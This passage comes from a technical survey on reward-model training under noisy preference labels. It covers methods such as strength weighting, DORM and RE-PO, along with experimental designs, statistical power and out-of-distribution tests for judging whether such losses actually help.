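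With the plain loss, accuracy on HH peaked and then fell as training continued, while with corrected labels it stayed stable. The plain loss still reached the higher peak on the original validation labels, but this advantage disappeared on the validation labels that GPT-4 had cleaned. The plain model had apparently learned errors that the training and validation sets shared, so a robustness test that uses ordinary held-out labels can favor a model that has learned their errors.

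Language models trained against the corrected reward models also did better. On 100 harmful prompts, GPT-4 preferred the soft-label version 69 times and the ordinary one 7 times. On helpfulness, it preferred the soft-label version 24 to 16. A version that used a margin based on the same gaps, without correcting any labels, beat the ordinary one 22 to 6 on harmful prompts and tied it 21 to 21 on helpfulness. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, an earlier version of the work, reports that reinforcement learning was steadier with the corrected models. These comparisons used the errors already in the data, so they don't show how much influence each error had.

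In *DORM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added known errors. Their method initially weights each comparison by exp(u − γq), where u measures how much the model's prediction varies when random parts of the network are switched off, q measures how far the label is from the average prediction, and γ is a number the developer chooses. A comparison therefore gets more weight when the model's predictions are uncertain, and less when the label disagrees with them. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on separate, clean validation examples.

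| Labels flipped | DORM | Ordinary training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.5 | 66.8 | 2.7 |
| 5,000 | 67.3 | 64.1 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 65.6 | 62.0 | 3.6 |

Zhang and colleagues present DORM's higher RewardBench scores at every noise level as evidence of robustness, but three quarters of its final advantage existed before any labels were flipped. Flipping labels lowered DORM's score by 3.9 points and ordinary training's by 4.8. Only that 0.9-point difference reflects robustness, and without repeat runs, chance could explain a gap that small. DORM lost less than ordinary training on safety and reasoning but more on ordinary chat.

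The method also needs 10,000 clean examples to guide training on 50,000 noisy ones. Ordinary training received the same clean examples, but only as more training data. The researchers say their implementation assigns one weight to each source dataset rather than to each comparison. If the flipped labels were spread evenly across the sources, such weights couldn't single them out.

### Estimating annotator reliability step by step

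Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each annotator is while they train a language model. They use direct preference optimisation and similar methods, but the same equations work for a reward model:

1. Give every annotator a starting reliability η, the probability that one of their labels is correct. The researchers use 0.9.
2. For each label, take p = σ(gap), the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice, and calculate the probability w that the label is correct: w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
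3. Train on w as a soft label, so that the push is w − p.
4. Move the annotator's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average w of their labels in the current batch.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

Suppose the model has correctly learned a gap of 2 in favour of the superposition explanation of Schrödinger's cat. The table shows how strongly a label affects training when an annotator chooses the wrong or the right explanation.

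| Annotator's reliability | w, wrong label | Push, wrong label | w, correct label | Push, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |

With a reliability of 0.9, the wrong label pushes about four times as hard as a correct one, instead of seven times. With a reliability of 0.7, it pushes about twice as hard. Cao and colleagues write that a label with a low w turns the training towards the opposite preference, but by their equations this happens only if the annotator's reliability is below 0.5. Above 0.5, the label pushes less hard but in the same direction.

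To test the reliability estimates, the researchers treated GPT-4o's labels on UltraFeedback as the truth and added known amounts of noise. The estimates stayed close to the true values. When the researchers corrupted the labels of only one of two simulated annotators, the estimate for that annotator fell in line with the true reliability, and the other's barely changed. This is good evidence that the method can find unreliable annotators, but the researchers reported reliabilities rather than win rates for this experiment, so it doesn't show how much harm the method prevents.

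On ordinary data, with UltraFeedback prompts and a Mistral model, the method raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5%. These data don't identify annotators, so the method treated all labels as coming from one person. The gain was 7 points with a starting reliability of 0.9, but only 2 to 3 points with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. On MultiPref, where the method could estimate a reliability for each of 227 annotators, the gain was 3.0 points with Mistral and 4.4 with Llama.

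### Rare labels that are correct

All three methods treat disagreement with the model as a sign of a labeling error, but a label can also disagree because the model is wrong. Suppose most annotators wrongly prefer the entanglement explanation, and the reward model learns to score it 2 points higher. If a physicist picks the superposition explanation, that label will look like an error. The ten reward models would probably also score the entanglement explanation higher and flip the physicist's label, and DORM would tend to reduce the label's weight.

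Estimating reliability can spread the damage to the physicist's other labels. Suppose a physicist with a starting reliability of 0.9 sees only questions of this kind, and the model keeps preferring the wrong answers by 2 points. If each update replaces the reliability with the average w, it falls to 0.55, then 0.14, then 0.02. Below 0.5, every correct label pushes the model further towards the misconception. The gradual updates in step 4 slow this down but don't prevent it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method could trust wrong labels if the starting model were badly misaligned, although they didn't see this in their experiments.

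Correct but unusual labels occur in real data. Among the 500 comparisons that Wang and Zheng's reward models ranked as most suspicious, 16% of the labels matched GPT-4's judgment. If GPT-4 is right, flipping all 500 would correct about 420 labels and spoil about 80. Those 80 may well be the most useful for training a reward model, such as an expert's correction or the preference of a minority who read a request differently.

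Stated strength has an advantage here because it comes from the annotator, not the model. If the physicist says "much better", the label keeps its full weight however strongly the model disagrees. For the same reason, strength weighting can't protect against an annotator who is confidently wrong. One could combine the two kinds of evidence by asking an expert to review strong preferences that contradict the model, instead of flipping or discarding them.

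### Measuring the influence of a wrong label

A test of robustness needs a measure that responds before rankings change. One option is the average reward gap on held-out comparisons, with the trusted better response always written first. If G is this average after training on the original labels, and G′ is the average after researchers flip n of them, then

influence per flipped label = (G − G′) / (G × n)

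This is the share of the average gap that each flipped label removes. Dividing by G matters because different losses produce scores on different scales. Suppose researchers flip 500 labels out of 10,000. Under the plain loss, the average gap falls from 1.73 to 1.48, as the earlier formula predicts for pairs on which 85% of people agree. That is a drop of 14.5%, or 2.9% per hundred flipped labels. Under a margin loss, the gap might fall from 4.0 to 3.6, which is a larger drop in absolute terms but only 10%, or 2% per hundred flipped labels.

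Flipping a label removes a correct label and adds a wrong one. To separate these effects, the researchers can train a third model without the comparisons whose labels were flipped. The difference in performance between this model and the one trained on the flipped labels is the harm done by the wrong labels. If flipping does no more harm than deleting, the loss has fully neutralised the errors.

Because this measure is an average, it can hide a few large changes, so evaluations should also report accuracy on the same trusted labels and results for the held-out comparisons most similar to the flipped ones. A smaller score gap matters less in best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. Harm grows faster as errors accumulate, so influence at 5% noise isn't comparable with influence at 40%. Training runs with different random seeds and no flipped labels show how much the gap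 varies by chance.

### Four kinds of noise for a fair test

Each loss should do best against errors of the kind it was designed for, so a test with only one kind of noise can favour almost any of them. Four conditions would cover the main possibilities:

- **Uniform flips.** Researchers reverse labels at random and leave each one's stated strength as it was.
- **Flips among weak preferences.** They reverse the same number of labels, but only where the annotator said "slightly better".
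- **Confident flips by a few annotators.** They reverse all the labels from a small group and set the strength of each to "much better".
- **Corrupted strength.** They shuffle the strengths among comparisons and leave every preference pointing the right way.

The rough voting measure gives a prediction for each condition. The predictions are for the same 1,000 comparisons as before (500 slight, 300 clear and 200 strong), assuming that all the labels start out correct and that 200 are flipped in each of the first three conditions. The middle columns show how many error-free comparisons the resulting data are equivalent to.

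| Condition | Plain loss | Weights 1, 2 and 3 | Predicted winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 360 | 297 | Plain loss, unless a method can find the errors by comparing labels with the model |
| Flips among weak preferences | 360 | 483 | Weights, or dropping weak preferences (500) |
| Confident flips by a few annotators | 360 | 126 | Estimated annotator reliability (800 if it ignores the group) |
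| Corrupted strength | 1,000 | 826 | Plain loss |

When every label is equally likely to be flipped, preference strength doesn't help identify the wrong ones, so weighting by it only reduces precision. The failure of Gao and colleagues' filter supports this prediction. Methods that compare labels with the model's predictions could still help, because a flipped label conflicts with correct labels on similar questions.

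Weighting should clearly help when 40% of the slight preferences are wrong, as in this example. At about 20%, it would neither help nor hurt, even if every other label were correct. Soft labels should also do well in this example, but margins should not.

Confident flips, in which annotators reverse the correct label and always pick the top strength level, are the worst case for weighting by preference strength, because the weights triple the influence of every error. Ranking comparisons within each annotator's work should do about as well as the plain loss, because an annotator who always picks the top level gives no information about which preferences are stronger. Methods that estimate reliability should easily identify these annotators if they label ordinary prompts. A fair test would also include a few annotators whose labels are unusual but correct, to check whether the same methods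 discount them.

Corrupting the strength ratings can't affect the plain loss, which doesn't use them. It makes weights less precise, but each comparison still pushes the reward gap in the right direction. It can do more harm to margins, ordinal regression and ResponseRank, which use strength to decide how large the reward gaps should be. In Kaufmann and colleagues' synthetic tests, ResponseRank scored about nine points below the plain loss when strength was shuffled. A milder test could have a single vendor always overstate strength by one level, an error that shared thresholds can't correct.

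These predictions concern the order of the losses more than the sizes of the differences between them. The voting measure treats all comparisons as equally informative and doesn't account for how soon a strong preference stops affecting the model's updates once the model has learned it.

For a fair comparison, every loss needs the same altered labels for training and access to the same clean data. If DORM gets 10,000 clean validation examples, the other methods should have them too, for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. Testing four losses under four conditions with five random seeds takes 80 runs at a single noise level, plus 20 on unaltered labels, which is practical with a small model.

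The hardest part is finding labels to trust before adding errors. Researchers can use comparisons on which several annotators agreed, but these are easier than average and include few weak preferences. Labels from a strong reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' study, cover every level of difficulty, but their preference strengths come from the model rather than a person. If prompts have checkable answers, researchers can determine which response is better without either problem, and annotators can still rate how much better it is.

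## Testing whether the gain carries over to new data

A loss can tolerate added label errors and still produce a reward model that works only on comparisons like those it trained on. The studies of human ratings of preference strength described above can't show whether the gain carries over to new data, because none reports repeated runs of both the plain and the weighted loss. A decisive experiment would train a reward model with each version of the loss on the same comparisons, repeat each run many times, and test on data that differ from the training set in known ways.

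### Eight versions of the training run

Suppose a project has 10,000 comparisons, each with one annotator's choice and a strength rating of slight, clear or strong. The developer trains eight versions of the reward model.

| Version | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | – | The baseline |
| Weighted loss | Plain loss | The total effect of weighting |
| Weighted loss, weights shuffled among comparisons | Weighted loss | The information in the ratings |
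| Margin loss | Weighted loss | Whether strength works better as a target for the gap than as emphasis |
| Soft labels | Plain loss | Whether smaller gaps for weak preferences help |
| Ordinal regression | Margins and soft labels | The benefit of learning the spacing instead of choosing it |
| Plain loss, weak preferences dropped | Weighted loss | Whether weak preferences still teach the model something |
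| Plain loss with extra labels | Weighted loss | Whether the ratings are worth their cost |

The shuffled version, a permuted-strength control, separates the benefit of the information in the ratings from the harm of unequal weights, which reduce the effective sample size. Suppose accuracy is 70.0% with the plain loss, 69.2% with shuffled weights and 70.8% with real weights. Unequal weights then lower accuracy by 0.8 points, and the information in the ratings raises it by 1.6.

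Shuffling the weights only within each annotator's comparisons preserves any link between how often an annotator says "much better" and how reliable that annotator is. If the real weights beat weights shuffled across the whole dataset but not weights shuffled within annotators, the gain comes from giving reliable annotators more weight. In that case, weighting annotators by their measured accuracy would probably work better.

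Margins, soft labels and ordinal regression should each be tested with shuffled strength ratings too. Soft labels, for example, keep reward gaps small even when the ratings are meaningless, and that alone might help on new data. Soft labels and ordinal regression can also learn from ties, which the plain and weighted losses discard, so the developer should test each of these two methods with and without ties.

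The number of extra labels depends on how long the ratings take. If rating strength adds 5% to the time per comparison, 10,000 ratings take as long as 500 labels. Relabelling 600 comparisons to check reliability takes as long as another 600 labels, so the plain loss should get 11,100 comparisons in this version. In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, weighting was worth about 10% more data, so the two methods could perform about equally well.

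### Keeping the comparison fair

Weights should average 1 so that weighting the loss doesn't also make the training steps larger. Every version should get the same number of tuning attempts, for instance twelve combinations of learning rate and training length. Ordinal regression has an additional setting to tune, the penalty on its thresholds, but should still get the same number of attempts.

The developer should choose settings and checkpoints by their accuracy on separate validation comparisons, and use the test sets only once. Accuracy is a better criterion than loss because adding a margin changes what a given loss value means. All comparisons that share a prompt should go in the same split. For each random seed, every version should use the same splits, data order and starting parameters, so that random variation in these doesn't cause differences between versions.

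How comparisons are grouped into training batches can matter as much as preference strength. ResponseRank needs related comparisons in the same batch. When Kaufmann and colleagues grouped comparisons that way but kept the plain loss, accuracy rose by 0.9 points on held-out MultiPref comparisons and by 0.4 points on RewardBench 2. Both the 0.4-point gain and the 0.6 points that ranking by stated strength added on RewardBench 2 could easily be due to chance.

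### How many test items and runs

Wang and colleagues' models scored around 92% on RewardBench. If each of its 2,985 prompts counts equally, the standard error of one such score is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 2,985) = 0.0050, or 0.5 percentage points

RewardBench averages over categories of unequal size, which raises this to about 0.6. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 0.5 × √2, or 0.7 points, so chance could plausibly explain any gap below about 1.4 points.

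A paired test is more sensitive because both models answer the same prompts, and only the prompts on which they differ reveal which is better. Suppose the weighted model alone is right on 104 prompts and the plain model alone on 75, a gap of 1 point. McNemar's test compares these counts:

(104 − 75) / √(104 + 75) = 2.2 standard errors

Chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. But if the models disagreed on 10% of prompts instead of 6%, the same 1-point gap would be only 1.7 standard errors, and chance would produce it about 8% of the time. Even with 6% disagreement, an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point difference requires about 4,700 prompts.

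RewardBench 2 is less precise for this purpose because its six domains count equally, although one has only 102 prompts and another only 160. The domain results that Malik and colleagues list for their top-scoring model imply a standard error of roughly 1.1 points on its average score of 84.1.

McNemar's test shows whether one trained model beats another, but not whether one loss beats another, because training again with either loss would produce a different model. The number of training runs needed to compare the losses depends on how much scores vary between runs. The table assumes independent runs, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true gain.

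| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per version for a 1-point gain | Runs per version for a 0.6-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4 | 11 |
| 1 point | 16 | 44 |
| 2 points | 63 | 174 |
| 3 points | 141 | 392 |

The last row is close to the variation estimated earlier for Kaufmann and colleagues' scores on RewardBench 2. Each of their runs used a new data split, which adds variation that matched splits partly remove. If matched runs of two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the developer needs half as many runs. Ten runs of the plain loss will give a rough idea of which row applies. If the developer can't run every version enough times, they can still do so for the plain loss, real weights, shuffled weights and extra labels, and treat the other versions as exploratory.

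More runs don't compensate for too few test prompts, since every run uses the same ones. A confidence interval should therefore come from resampling prompts and runs together.

### Tests at increasing distance from the training data

Each test set should add a known kind of novelty.

| Test | What is new | If the gain disappears here, the model may have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | Prompts | Individual training comparisons |
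| New annotators | The people judging | The original annotators' habits |
| New domain | The subject, such as medicine | Cues that work only for familiar subjects |
| Newer responses | The systems that wrote the responses | Flaws typical of older systems |
| Public benchmarks | Almost everything, including the meaning of "better" | Any of these |

A model that has learned the original annotators' shared errors scores higher than it should on held-out labels from the same people. For the middle three tests, the developer should therefore use a panel of about five people who labelled none of the training data, with experts for specialist subjects. Testing the same prompts with both older and newer responses shows whether changing the responses alone affects the result.

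Developers may have tuned their models to public benchmarks. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves. They consider this a possible sign that developers had optimised for the first version.

### When gains on familiar data fail elsewhere

A reward model that does better on data like its training data can do worse on other data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a small reward model on one dataset's labels, used it to label further comparisons, and trained a larger model on those labels. They then tested the larger model on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in its category. They ran each experiment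 with three random seeds.

The table gives accuracy for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. "Confidence-based" training pushes the larger model towards its own confident predictions when they conflict with the smaller model's labels. "Anchored" training penalises the larger model if its internal representations move far from their original values. Anthropic Helpful is the helpfulness part of HH.

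| Training of the larger model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Small model's labels, plain | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Small model's labels, confidence-based | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Small model's labels, anchored | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |

A developer who tested only on HelpSteer3 would choose plain training, which scored 3.8 points higher there than the confidence-based method. On Anthropic Helpful, plain training scored 6.6 points lower. The ranking of these two methods reversed between familiar and new data in 11 of the study's 24 combinations of model family, training dataset and new dataset. Many of the differences were below a point, so some reversals are probably noise, but held-out accuracy on familiar data was little better than chance at predicting which method would do better on new data.

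Even the model trained on human labels was 18.4 points less accurate on Anthropic Helpful than on HelpSteer3. A model trained on human labels from Anthropic Helpful itself reached only 72.6% there, so about 6.7 points of the drop reflect a harder or noisier test, and only the remaining 11.7 reflect the mismatch between the datasets. To separate these effects, an experiment on preference strength also needs a reference model trained on human labels from each new domain.

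Le and colleagues also estimated how much poor labels contributed to the gap on new data. On average, plain training on the small model's labels left the larger model 6.4 points below a model trained on the new dataset's own labels. Training on the original dataset's own labels left a gap of 5.2 points, so the small model's labels added only 1.2. That figure understates the total effect of noise, because the datasets' own labels contain errors too. The result still suggests that remedies for noisy labels, such as strength weighting, can close only part of the gap on unfamiliar data. Anchoring needs no strength ratings and added about 14% to training time in one representative run, so a developer worried mainly about new data could try it first.

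The study did not use preference strength, and its datasets differ in many ways. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the annotators followed different instructions. The researchers therefore can't say which difference caused a given failure.

### Accuracy at each level of strength

Weighting concentrates training on strong preferences, so it may improve accuracy on easy pairs but reduce it on close ones. In this made-up example, a separate panel has rated the strength of the preference in each of 1,000 test comparisons.

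| Panel's rating | Comparisons | Plain loss | Weighted loss | Change in correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 500 | 62% | 60% | −10 |
| Clear | 300 | 75% | 77% | +6 |
| Strong | 200 | 88% | 92% | +8 |
| All | 1,000 | 71.1% | 71.5% | +4 |

The overall gain of 0.4 points includes a 2-point loss on slight preferences, which make up half the comparisons. That loss may be acceptable if the strong preferences involve dangerous advice, but a developer whose language model already avoids serious mistakes most needs accuracy on slight preferences. Detecting a 2-point loss takes about 3,900 slight preferences if the two reward models disagree on 20% of them.

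Averages can hide differences in style in the same way. In one of Afsharrad and colleagues' set-ups, the margin loss and ordinal regression had similar overall scores on RM-Bench (65.7% and 65.1%), but scored 36.3% and 48.7% on its hard setting. Part of that difference may be due to chance.

### Measuring whether the model learned strength

Accuracy depends only on the direction of each preference, so to test whether a model has learned preference strength, the developer has to compare the sizes of its reward gaps with a measure of strength from outside the model.

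The calibration test compares each model's predicted choice probabilities with the share of the panel that voted for each response. Margins inflate reward gaps by design, so the developer should first multiply each model's scores by a single number, chosen to minimise the plain loss on validation data. A weighted model may still be badly calibrated after this correction, but this matters only if the developer wants choice probabilities.

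Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on the scale of the scores or on which response wins. The Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) takes pairs of responses x and x′ and compares the absolute difference in true value, u, with the absolute difference in the model's score, r:

PDC = correlation between |u(x) − u(x′)| and |r(x) − r(x′)|

A value of 1 means the model's gaps are perfectly in line with the true ones, and 0 means their sizes are unrelated. The table shows this measure for three imaginary models on four pairs.

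| Flaw in the worse response | True gap | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untidy formatting | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Missing detail | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Wrong date | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Dangerous advice | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| PDC | | 0 | 1 | 0.84 |

Model A ranks every pair correctly but penalizes untidy formatting as heavily as dangerous advice. Model B's score gaps are all in proportion to the strength of the preferences, but it ranks one pair the wrong way round. The PDC ignores which answer a model ranks higher, so a model that scores the dangerous answer far above the safe one can still do well on it. The measure is therefore useful only alongside accuracy. A few extreme gaps can also dominate the PDC, which is a reason to report a rank correlation as well.

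In Kaufmann and colleagues' synthetic tests, where the true scores were known, the plain loss reached a PDC of 0.50 to 0.53 without any strength data. ResponseRank reached 0.56 to 0.68 with strength data, but 0.23 to 0.27 when the researchers shuffled the strengths. A strength-aware loss should therefore be compared with the plain loss's PDC rather than with zero.

Real responses have no known true value. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on the full dataset and treating the reward gaps it predicts as the truth for models trained on smaller subsets. That is a reasonable check during development, but the full-data model will share any biases in the data, and the comparison may favour models trained with the same plain loss. The average strength rating from a panel of new annotators is a more independent reference. Disagreement among the annotators lowers every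 model's correlation with the ratings, but it shouldn't favour one loss over another.

RewardBench 2 includes a small test of near-ties, with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model that scores "red" at 3.0, "green" at 2.6 and a wrong answer at 1.8 meets both conditions. A model trained with the plain loss may do poorly here if annotators had to choose between equally good answers, so strength ratings could plausibly help.

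### From reward model to language model

Better rankings are useful only if they lead to better responses. Malik and colleagues tested this with best-of-N sampling, using 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven benchmarks. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. But the models varied widely in quality, so the correlation doesn't show that a gain of 1 point would noticeably improve the chosen responses. In a smaller test by Le and colleagues, reward models from three training methods ranked in the same order by pairwise accuracy as they did when choosing among four responses.

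The link is weaker in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues also trained a language model against 17 reward models. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 led to similar final performance, so a 1-point gain from strength weighting would probably make no visible difference. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different family than the language model or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

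Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker link between a reward model's accuracy and the true improvement from training against it. They trained four small language models against 13 reward models, three times each, and treated a separate reward model's scores as the truth. The rank correlation between accuracy and true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The study shows that accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between reward models, but it doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant, because with 13 reward models a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.8.

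The researchers explain why some errors do no harm. Reinforcement learning makes responses more likely if they score above the language model's current average. A wrong score has little effect if it stays below that average, or if the language model hardly ever produces the response. An error can even help, as it did in a simplified simulation where the best response had a reward of 1, a more common mediocre one had 0.8, and all others had −1. With the correct rewards, training drifted to the mediocre response and stalled there. When the researchers wrongly gave that response −1 as well, training went straight to the best one.

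Shang and colleagues turn this into harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected response scores below the language model's average for that prompt. Suppose the average is 2.0 and the preferred response scores 1.2. A rejected response that scores 1.5 doesn't count as an error, but one that scores 2.5 does. This measure usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation stayed below 0.4.

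The value of strength weighting's gain on strong preferences therefore depends on how often the language model produces terrible responses, because ranking such responses too high does almost no harm if the model never produces them. Before starting reinforcement learning, the developer should measure the reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses from that language model.

Accuracy can also decline during training. In a small illustrative experiment in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model was accurate on the initial system's outputs but quickly became less accurate as the system changed. The true reward rose at first and then fell. Testing only at the end of training could favour whichever reward model failed later, so the developer should evaluate several checkpoints and have people compare fresh pairs of responses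 at each.

The tests of the language model could cover only the plain loss, real weights, shuffled weights and extra labels:

1. Generate 64 responses to each test prompt, and let every reward model choose from the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. The reward models share the same candidates, which makes this test cheap and precise. Larger sets give a reward model more chances to pick a response that it overrates.
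2. Run reinforcement learning with a language model from the same family as the reward models, on prompts like those in their training data. Divide each reward model's scores by their standard deviation on the initial responses, so that large margins don't weaken the penalty for drift.
3. Use a different reward model from each version for every run. Five runs against one reward model would show how much reinforcement learning varies, but not how much the loss matters.
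4. Have people compare the final responses without knowing which version produced them. A stronger model can do most of this work if the developer checks it against people and it had no part in producing the training labels.

Small improvements require many judgments here too. Detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 800 independent comparisons, and 52% takes about 4,900.

### Deciding in advance what would count

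With eight versions, five test sets and several measures, some differences will look significant by chance. Before training, the developer should write down one main comparison, the smallest gain worth having, and the number of runs. A suitable main comparison is between the weighted loss and the plain loss with extra labels, tested on newer responses to unfamiliar prompts and judged by a new panel. The table assumes the smallest gain worth having is 1 point.

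| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Real weights beat both extra labels and shuffled weights by at least 1 point, the intervals exclude zero, and the language model's responses are no worse | Supports strength weighting |
| Real weights beat the plain loss and shuffled weights, but not extra labels | The ratings contain useful information, but more labels are at least as good a purchase |
| Real and shuffled weights do equally well, within a narrow interval | Refutes the claim that strength information caused any gain |
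| The gain is clear on held-out pairs, but its interval on new data lies entirely below 1 point | Refutes a useful gain on new data |
| The interval for the main comparison includes both 0 and 1 point | Leaves the question open |
| The reward model improves, but the interval for the language model's win rate includes both 50% and a useful improvement | Supports better rankings, and leaves their practical value open |

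An inconclusive result should be followed by a new experiment with more runs or test prompts, because adding runs to the original one until the gap becomes significant would greatly increase the chance of a false positive.

Even a clear result applies only to the dataset and base model tested. Afsharrad and colleagues found that the ranking of weights and margins changed with both. Once the intervals are narrow enough, testing on a second dataset from different annotators is therefore more useful than further runs on the first.
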